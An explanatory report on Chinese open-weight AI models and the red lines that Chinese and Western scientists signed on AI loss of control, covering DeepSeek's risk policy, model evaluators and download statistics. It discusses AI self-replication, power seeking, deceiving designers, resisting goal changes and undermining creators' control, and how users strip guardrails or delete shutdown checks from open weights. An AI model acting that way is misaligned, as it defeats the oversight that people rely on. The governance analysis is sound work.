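# Chinese open-weight AI models and Chinese scientists' red lines on loss of control

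## Open weights, loss of control and the Chinese actors involved

Anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. Chinese firms have become the main source of the strongest open-weight models since January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Over roughly the same period, a group of senior Chinese scientists has signed joint statements with Western colleagues on "red lines" for AI, under which no system should copy itself, improve itself or escape human control. China's president, Xi Jinping, backed both causes in one speech in July 2026. Some people are also involved in both. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, signed the 2024 statement on red lines, and his firm publishes its models' weights.

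### What a developer gives away

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. The Centre for Future Generations describes them in *Beyond the binary* as the parameters that govern how a model prioritises different parts of its input. To produce an answer, a computer puts the input through a long series of calculations with the weights. Anyone who has the file and powerful enough computers can run the model.

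A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access to the model as a hosted service. A person types into a website or app, or a customer's program sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the developer's computers run the model and send back only the reply. The developer can instead publish the weights. Recipients can then run the model on their own computers, study how it works and change it to suit themselves, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). The most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, so some users go to a third company that has downloaded the weights and rents out access.

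Open-weight models are less open than open-source software, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. Chinese officials and firms still mostly call them 开源 (*kaiyuan*, "open source"). The official phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed. Webster interprets the phrase as now referring to open weights while keeping its older, broader meaning.

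The developer of a hosted model runs guardrails around it: filters that check requests and answers, and monitors that look for suspicious use. These are separate programs on the developer's own computers, so they are not included when it releases the weights. The developer then has less control over how people use the model, as 刘 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the business outlet Yicai. The released weights do keep any caution built in by training, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with weapons. But a recipient can weaken that tendency with further training, and the developer will not see it happen. To account for this, DeepSeek now tests a model with the guardrails switched off before releasing the weights, under a policy it published in December 2026.

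Developers also cannot recall open weights after publishing them. In June 2026, the US government ordered that foreign nationals should have no access to the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every user in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). It could do so because the weights were on computers it controlled. A developer cannot disable copies that other people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, but the old one still works for anyone who prefers it.

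### Loss of control and misuse

DeepSeek's policy defines loss of control (失控, *shikong*) as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, 赵 (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. The company counts several behaviours as loss of control, including self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, the pursuit of power, and the creation of other AI systems without human direction.

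Misuse differs from loss of control, in which nobody controls the machine's behaviour any longer. A criminal who downloads a model and has it write malicious software is still in full control of it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists "misuse and loss of control" as separate risks. It comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have drafted statements since 2023. Its red lines cover both risks, including weapons design and self-replication. The most recent IDAIS meeting dealt mainly with misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a text about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse that treats loss of control as a challenge further ahead.

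Much of the worry about open weights is also about misuse, which is easily confused with loss of control. Evidence that a published model helps hackers is not, by itself, evidence that the model will escape human control. But misuse can lead to loss of control, for example if someone instructs a model to copy itself from server to server and then loses track of the copies. Open weights put more people in a position to try this.

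People who test models also distinguish between capability, which is what a model is able to do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. According to 刘, DeepSeek illustrates this with deception, treating a model that can deceive but shows no inclination to do so as a different case from one that does deceive.

### *Anquan* and the two meanings of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. In English, safety roughly refers to accidents and unintended machine behavior, and security to attackers and spies. Official Chinese texts often leave the meaning open, so translators have to choose. Webster's translation of Xi's July speech includes a call to "ensure security and controllability", while Xinhua, the state news agency, translates 安全可控 in a Commerce Ministry statement as "safe and controllable".

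"Control" is the harder of the two words to interpret, as the same ministry statement shows. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposed export controls on 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The state broadcaster carried the ministry's explanation as 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Explaining the list as a whole, the ministry's spokesperson spoke of guarding against 技术失控, which Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) translates as "losing control over technologies". A process for making solar cells cannot act on its own, so the fear there must be that the technology reaches people the state has not approved. For AI alone, the spokesperson described the aim as keeping AI always under human control. That sounds like the scientists' meaning, but the example given was malicious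 code in the hands of hostile groups. Later in the same answer, the spokesperson mentioned the risks of AI technology "spreading and 失控", where 失控 could have either meaning.

Official use of the term is sometimes clearer. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in which future AI might obtain resources on its own, replicate itself and seek power. Webster cites Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for the sensible middle view that "control" in Xi's speech certainly includes preventing rogue AI but is broader than that.

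The ambiguity matters a good deal for open weights. A government that wants to keep control of its technology has a reason to stop weights from leaving the country even if no model could escape its users' control. A restriction made for that reason could look like a victory for the scientists even though their argument played no part in it.

### Who is involved

Concern about AI safety in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The best known of the signatories is Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who is now also at Tsinghua, convened the first dialogue with Yao and two Western colleagues. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also lists the governance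 scholar Xue Lan, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Besides Zhang Peng, the signatories from industry include Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

At least seven Chinese developers release capable systems with open weights, by the count in *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Six firms matter most here:

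- DeepSeek, which made R1, calls itself a research team exploring AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in DeepSeek's own account of how its models work.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which developers use around the world.
- Moonshot AI is a start-up that released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, the date given in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre.
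- Z.ai is the newer name of Zhipu AI, and its GLM-5.2 comes close to the leading American models at a fraction of their cost.
- MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up that also publishes weights.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes Doubao, one of the most widely used models in China.

The firms do not form an open-weight party. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each keep some models closed and publish others.

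China's Ministry of Commerce runs export controls, and in early summer 2026 it led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator behind the 2024 safety framework, issued joint guidelines in May 2026 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The committee TC260 sets technical standards. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) describes it as the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI.

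The evaluators test whether models are dangerous. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, and the laboratory tests models against it. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas of risk, including strategic deception and AI research that runs without human control. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, updated the work to February 2026. Lu Chaochao, a co-author of the update, signed the dialogues' Venice statement in 2024. Concordia AI also evaluates models for the firms that make them. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reported for the technology outlet Zhidongxi that DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of its V4-Pro model. Fangcun AI is another Chinese evaluator.

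### Dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2023 | First dialogue, at Ditchley Park near Oxford | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Second dialogue, in Beijing; statement on red lines | IDAIS |
| September 2024 | Chinese AI safety framework with a loss-of-control scenario | The Straits Times |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights | Webster |
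| 22–25 July 2025 | Fourth dialogue, in Shanghai; statement on deception and human control | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| 3 June 2026 | Tsinghua University announces the London Declaration of the fifth dialogue | Tsinghua University |
| 8 July 2026 | Press reports of official talks on limiting foreign access to top models | The Straits Times |
| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 | CSET |
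| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference opens in Shanghai with Xi Jinping present | Webster |
| 16 October 2026 | Ministry of Commerce proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | 商务部 |
| 25 November 2026 | Concordia AI publishes its evaluation of a DeepSeek model | 程 |
| 3 December 2026 | DeepSeek publishes its risk management policy | 程 |

### Where the two positions could conflict

Chinese scientists' wish to keep AI under control conflicts with Chinese companies' release of open weights only if publishing weights makes a red line more likely to be crossed, or a crossing harder to reverse. The red lines concern what an AI system does or is able to do, while publishing weights affects who has a copy. A model too weak to copy itself stays too weak however many people download it. A model that could copy itself without human approval would be over the line even if its developer never released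 it, because the scientists worded that limit as something no system "should be able to" do.

Neither condition holds automatically. Publishing a model's weights lets many more operators alter it and run it without guardrails, which should raise the odds that one of them takes it over a red line. It also lets outside researchers inspect the model and find faults that its developer missed, which should lower the odds. As for reversal, no one can recall published weights, but no one could recall a closed model that had copied itself onto other people's servers either. Open weights make a difference when a model begins to misbehave without having copied itself, because no one can switch an open model off everywhere.

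The first of three disputes is whether any Chinese model already released comes near the red lines. If none does, the conflict lies in the future, though perhaps not far off. Webster reports a consensus in Silicon Valley that the leading open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, put the lag of open-weight models in general at under a year.

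People also disagree about whether publishing a model's weights increases the danger of losing control, compared with offering the same model as a hosted service. Someone who thinks it doesn't can sign the red lines and publish weights without contradicting themselves, however capable the model is.

The remaining dispute is whether any rule for release, such as a mandatory test or an approval body, could satisfy the scientists and still leave the firms with models worth publishing. This question matters only if publishing the models does add danger. If it does, the answer depends heavily on whether anyone can detect a dangerous model before its weights are released.

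## What the Chinese scientists signed

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have signed five joint statements, the first in October 2023 and the latest in April 2026. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all five. The signatories mentioned open-source models in a single phrase of the first statement and addressed open weights directly in the fifth. In between, they wrote mostly about what a developer should have to prove before training or deploying a powerful model.

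### Oxford and Beijing: from registration to red lines

The first dialogue produced the Oxford statement, which appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Nineteen people signed it, four of them from Chinese institutions. They saw misuse as the near-term danger, but they also saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

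The signatories asked governments to make registration mandatory for anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain capability threshold. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers, and they wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They called for red lines but did not yet define them. For the most advanced models, a developer would have to satisfy regulators, during training and before deployment, that the system would not cross these lines. The Chinese version is slightly stricter, because there the developer does this to obtain the regulators' approval. If a system crossed a line, it would have to be shut down at once, "including all copies".

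The group wrote the five red lines in Beijing in March 2024, and the signatories expected to add more at later meetings.

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Power seeking | A system that takes actions to increase its own power and influence unduly |
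| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons convention |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | A system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines |

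Read literally, the red line on replication requires that an AI system be unable to copy itself without both approval and assistance. If an operator tells a model to copy itself to another server and the model does all the work alone, it had approval but no assistance, so it is the kind of system the signatories ruled out. The line covers exact copies and the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", but not the creation of weaker ones.

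The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so a developer can't meet them just by training a model to behave well. But a system crosses the power-seeking line only by acting. The weapons line mostly depends on how much a system adds to what people could already do.

To enforce the lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to start registering large models and training runs immediately. Their proposal, published by IDAIS, would also make access to global markets depend on whether a country's rules met a common standard, as checked by an international audit. Developers would bear the burden of proof, which they could meet with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

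### Venice, Shanghai and London: from proof to delay

In Venice in September 2024, the participants proposed how a developer might meet that burden. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument of the kind engineers make for other dangerous systems.

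The signatories did not think test results were enough to show that a model is safe, because tests give only a coarse picture of it. They asked for a "quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the magazine *Noema*, Gardels gave a slightly different wording, which requires the developer to show transparently that the probability of harm is low. Both wordings require more of a developer than failing to find a danger.

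States could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or deployment. After deployment, the signatories wanted continued monitoring and automatic checks that safely shut a model down if someone runs it in an environment it was not meant for. They asked national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. In the longer term, they hoped for an international regime that would prevent anyone from developing, not just releasing, models that pose global catastrophic risks.

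By the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the participants were treating loss of control as partly a current problem. They wrote that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS summarises the statement as making three requests. Developers should have to test their models rigorously and monitor them before and after deployment. Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should find ways to build systems that are safe from the start.

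The Shanghai red lines prohibit certain actions by AI, whereas most of the Beijing ones prohibited abilities. Limits on actions are easier for a capable model to satisfy and may be easier to verify, although an inspector would have to observe a violation as it happened.

The fifth dialogue took place in London on 17–19 April 2026. The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year, people with very few resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They asked governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and, where warranted, a delay. In biology, they proposed graded oversight modelled on the safety levels of pathogen laboratories. The relevant authorities would get early access to potentially dangerous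 models, so that developers would not be the only ones judging them.

### Who signed, and for whom they work

The table gives the main Chinese signatories of the first four statements, with the posts IDAIS lists for them. The details for Shanghai come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Signatory | Post | Statements, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
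| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | All four |
| Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | All four |
| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Fu Ying (傅莹) | Former diplomat | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Director of an AI ethics and governance centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
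| Zhang HongJiang (张宏江) | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) | Chairman, BAAI | Beijing |
| Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) | Director, BAAI | Beijing, Venice |
| Zhang Peng (张鹏) | Founder and chief executive, Zhipu AI | Beijing |
| Tang Jie (唐杰) | Chief scientist, Zhipu AI | Venice |
| Li Hang (李航) | Head of research, ByteDance | Beijing |
| Zhu Yibo (朱亦博) | Co-founder, StepFun | Shanghai |
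| Tian Tian (田天) | Chief executive, RealAI | Beijing, Shanghai |
| Yang Yaodong (杨耀东) | Head of an alignment research group at Peking University | Beijing, Venice |
| Lu Chaochao (陆超超) | Research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Venice, Shanghai |
| Pan Xudong (潘旭东) | Associate professor, Fudan University | Shanghai |
| Wei Kai (魏凯) | Director of the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Shanghai |
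| Hu Naying (呼娜英) | Senior staff member, CAICT's AI institute | Shanghai |
| Brian Tse (谢旻希) | Founder and chief executive, Concordia AI | Shanghai |

IDAIS's own lists disagree about Zhang Ya-Qin, who attended the Venice meeting but is missing from one version of its signatories.

Academics outnumber industry people among the signatories, but some signatories work for open-weight developers. BAAI, a research institute that publishes its own models, co-hosted the Beijing meeting, and three of its leaders signed the red lines there. Zhipu's chief executive also signed in Beijing, and its chief scientist signed the Venice text six months later. The day after the Beijing signing, participants presented the red lines to senior officials and chief executives. One of them was Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the model developer 01.AI, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on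 AI Red Lines* (2024). By the organisers' own account, officials "expressed enthusiasm".

Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or MiniMax is on any of the four signatory lists. These firms produce a large part of China's open-weight models, so the statements can't be taken as the position of Chinese open-weight developers in general.

People signed the IDAIS statements in their own names, with their employers listed for identification. A later appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, also took signatures from organisations. Its organisers launched it during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi all signed it, as did organisations including BAAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

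Z.ai signed a call for governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached one by early December. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, so Z.ai could support the call without accepting the Beijing wording on replication, which its chief executive had signed only for himself.

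### What the statements mean for open release

In 2023 the signatories called for mandatory registration of powerful models, "including open-source copies and derivatives". A company that downloaded and adapted such a model would have had to tell its government. The Beijing text keeps registration but replaces the phrase with a call for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Neither the Venice text nor the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement specifically addresses open weights.

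There is no evidence that the newcomers from Zhipu and BAAI wanted the phrase removed. Zhang HongJiang, BAAI's chairman at the time, had signed the Oxford text with the phrase in it.

The Oxford demand to terminate "all copies" is the hardest to meet once weights are public. Anthropic could disable its hosted models for everyone in June 2026, but with public weights a government would have to find the copies first. It could probably find most of the large ones in use, because the biggest models need expensive hardware, much of it in the data centres that the signatories wanted governments to monitor. Regulators could then order companies to stop renting out access, but governments could not terminate every copy. An unused copy on a disk leaves no trace, smaller models derived from the original can run on cheaper machines, and some copies will be in countries whose governments refuse to help.

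The signatories asked governments to cooperate to "instantiate and preserve this capacity" for shutdown. They did not spell out what this implies for the release of model weights. If states must keep the ability to switch off any system that crosses a red line, then nobody should publish the weights of a system that might cross one. The demand gives no reason to withhold a model far below every line, because there would be no reason to shut it down. The difficult cases are models that are below the lines when the developer publishes them but that somebody else could push over with further training.

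The Venice demand for assurance before deployment is easier to reconcile with open weights, because a regulator can examine a model before its developer publishes it, just as it can before a hosted launch. A hosted model's safety case may rest partly on guardrails, but a developer about to publish weights would have to argue that the model can't cross a red line even after users have removed its refusals and connected it to tools that nobody tested. That argument is plausible for a weak model but gets harder to make as models improve.

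Much of what the Venice signatories wanted done after deployment does not work for models with public weights. A developer can't monitor copies on other people's machines, and a user who controls the machine can delete an automatic shutdown check. Public records of incidents would still be useful, since they depend on people reporting what went wrong. But a state that adopted the Venice proposals would have only one good opportunity to stop a dangerous open model, before its release.

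In London the signatories reached much the same conclusion, calling delays "particularly important for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible". Delays would give people time to assess a model's risks and repair the software flaws it could exploit.

The London signatories also proposed a safeguard that can still work after a model's weights are released. A developer can filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is more robust than training a model to refuse, because a user can't unlock knowledge the model doesn't have. A user with the right data could still teach it to the model, which is presumably why the signatories also wanted governments to protect the most worrying datasets on pathogens. They described filtering as one of the few options for open weights but did not expect it to be a lasting solution on its own.

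Another of their biological proposals is hard to reconcile with open release. They wrote that until society has better defences, the most dangerous biological capabilities "should be limited to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions", but nobody can limit a published model to validated users. The signatories did not conclude that a model with such capabilities must stay unpublished, and their advice to developers of frontier open-weight models suggests they expected releases to continue. Restricting these capabilities is compatible with open release only if filtering keeps them out of published models.

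Individual signatories' views on open source are harder to find. The public remarks by Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi that MIRI collected are about superhuman AI and international cooperation, not open weights. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie have led a company that publishes weights, so they are unlikely to read the red lines as a ban on doing so. The London declaration is the best guide to the views of Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Both accepted that open releases of frontier models are irreversible and that some should wait, but neither called for an end to them at the time.

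### The case for red lines

The scientists argue that even a small chance of an existential catastrophe is a reason to set limits early. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues measure a risk by the share of humanity it affects, the harm it does to those people, and the time it takes for life to return to normal. An existential risk is at the maximum on all three. People usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, but humanity could not learn from an accident that it did not survive.

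Zeng and colleagues also propose that red lines serve as "external fail-safe" limits, which must hold whatever goals an AI system has developed. Many researchers instead try to give AI systems good values so that they will choose to behave well, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Rules of this sort describe a system that is working properly, so they offer no protection if the mechanism inside it fails. Zeng and colleagues start from distrust of advanced AI, and they want clear prohibitions on the systems and on the people who build and run them, together with constant supervision.

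This is probably the best reason a signatory could give for worrying about open weights. External limits need someone outside the system who can watch it and intervene. With a hosted model, that can be the developer or a regulator. Once the weights are public, it is whoever runs each copy, and some of them won't bother. Good training can't make up for this, because the argument is about cases where training has failed.

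Showing that a particular model is dangerous enough to withhold also requires saying where the lines are and how to tell when a model is near them. Zeng and colleagues accepted the Beijing list as a first step, and Zeng had signed it himself, but they found it "somewhat ad hoc" and without a theory to justify it. The criticism seems fair. The Beijing text does not explain how much power is "undue" or how much help with weapons is "substantial", and a developer could interpret either word in its own favor.

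Some of the signatories have since become more worried. Shortly before the Shanghai meeting, Yao warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough. If he is right, the red line on deception matters more than the other four, because a model that can mislead its examiners makes every other test unreliable. In April 2026, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical method for doing it.

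### What signatories did afterwards

No government or company took on a legal duty when its employees signed these statements, and Zhipu went on publishing weights. A sceptic could reasonably say that signing required little sacrifice, particularly from a company whose models were then some way behind the frontier. The signatories' later actions are a better test of how serious they were.

In Venice the scientists had urged states to fund AI safety institutes. Several of them helped to build China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi are among its leaders. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) considered its emergence pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI but expected substantial domestic challenges.

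CnAISDA hosted a session at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. CAICT, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others used the session to release a framework of safety commitments for Chinese companies, as 汪淼 (2025) reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* for the technology site IT之家. The framework extends a set of industry commitments from December 2024 and adds, among other things, a commitment to guard against frontier risks. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT had signed the Shanghai statement that same week, and both hold posts in the industry alliance behind the earlier commitments. This overlap makes some influence on the framework likely, but the industry had begun this work before either signed. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

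Others have worked on how to measure the risks. Pan Xudong tests models for self-replication, and Lu Chaochao helped write the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk assessments. Hu Naying contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. Any rule based on red lines depends on this kind of research, because a regulator can't enforce a limit without a way to test for it.

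On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi also joined a public discussion of existential risk on Capitol Hill, chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Xue complained that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented. Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) presents the discussion as a joint warning by American and Chinese scholars.

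All this is more than a sceptic would predict, but each company still decides what to publish. That evidently did not satisfy the London signatories, who wanted governments and developers to set the thresholds for testing and delay "through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

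## Why Chinese firms publish their weights

Until governments agree on such a compact, each firm decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights. Most of China's leading developers publish theirs, mainly because this attracts attention and customers they would struggle to get with a closed model. They also argue that openness makes AI safer. But firms disagree about whether they can afford to keep giving away their best models.

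### How far ahead Chinese firms are

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing weights. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

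Developers also train Chinese models further to make new ones, called derivatives. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives started from a Chinese model, up from 10% in November 2023. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives Hugging Face's autumn count of Qwen derivatives as over 170,000, while the Qwen team claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026). *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that 49% of the models South Korean accounts published in the first eight months of 2026 had a Chinese base, up from 22% in 2025.

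These figures are a poor guide to the spread of powerful models. Lambert and Brand's data count every request for a model file as a download, including requests from automated test programs. A company that downloads a model once and then serves it to thousands of customers may count as one download. Most downloads are of small models, which hardly anyone worries will escape human control. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters make up 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion make up 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

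The Chinese lead in downloads is less secure among large models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of others of similar size. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 had far fewer than expected.

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from many developers. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That month, DeepSeek also took first place in weekly requests from Google, which had held it for 51 weeks. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and its figures exclude customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

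Most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models, so a user who chooses an American model may well be running Chinese weights.

The best open models are now close behind the best closed ones. On 1 September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked closed models in the first four places and open models in the next four, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Hugging Face estimates that open models take two to five months to match a closed model's score. Mozilla estimates about four months, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch had earlier estimated that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*.

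The gap depends heavily on the task. The table compares some scores from 2026, several of which the developers measured themselves.

| Task | Open Chinese model | Closed American model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 69% | Fable 5: 70%; best model: 74% | 凤凰网科技 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Kimi K3: 88.3 | Sol: 88.8 | Mozilla |
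| Harder software problems (FrontierSWE) | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Fable 5: 86.6 | Mozilla |
| Finding several facts in a very long text | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% | Mozilla |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% | 凤凰网科技 |

Most of the open models in the science test scored below 10%. A Chinese model can therefore be a few months behind in coding and much further behind in science. In coding, lower prices make up for some of the difference. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per DeepSWE task, compared with $13.41 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

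### From R1 to Kimi K3

Open release was not the obvious choice for Chinese firms before 2025. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, and Baidu's chief executive was one of the country's most vocal advocates of proprietary models. In March 2024, Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, thought it would probably be irrational to open-source a leading model. "It's the laggards who might do that," he said in an interview quoted in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba published weights with conditions. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek's December 2024 licence for its V3 model limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, and Alibaba restricted some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research.

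DeepSeek released R1 a month after V3 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute a model. The release wiped roughly $1 trillion off technology stocks. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, later said that its AI team had cancelled their holidays and slept at the office until they had a competing model. Alibaba published Qwen3 under a similarly permissive licence in April 2025, Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K2 that summer. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 100 Baidu releases on its platform in 2025, up from none in 2024, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters now have a permissive licence, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026).

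The models improved quickly too. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale became the first open model to reach gold-medal scores on International Math Olympiad questions, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic cut off foreign access to Fable 5. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. K3 immediately took first place on a leaderboard where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. By the end of November, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash.

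Western firms are trying to catch up. Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines all released notable open models in the autumn of 2026. Powerful open-weight models would therefore keep appearing even if every Chinese firm stopped publishing, though they would probably be weaker at first.

### Fame, trust and customers

Zhipu is the best-documented example of a firm's motives for publishing its weights. Li Zixuan, its director of product and generative AI strategy, said that R1 had changed the leadership's mind. "We realized that you can be really famous for open sourcing your model", he said, and still earn money from the API and other collaborations. He also thought a closed Chinese model had no chance in the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". Customers who download the weights don't have to send their data to a Chinese company or trust it to keep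 the service running. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes both of Li's remarks from a November 2025 interview.

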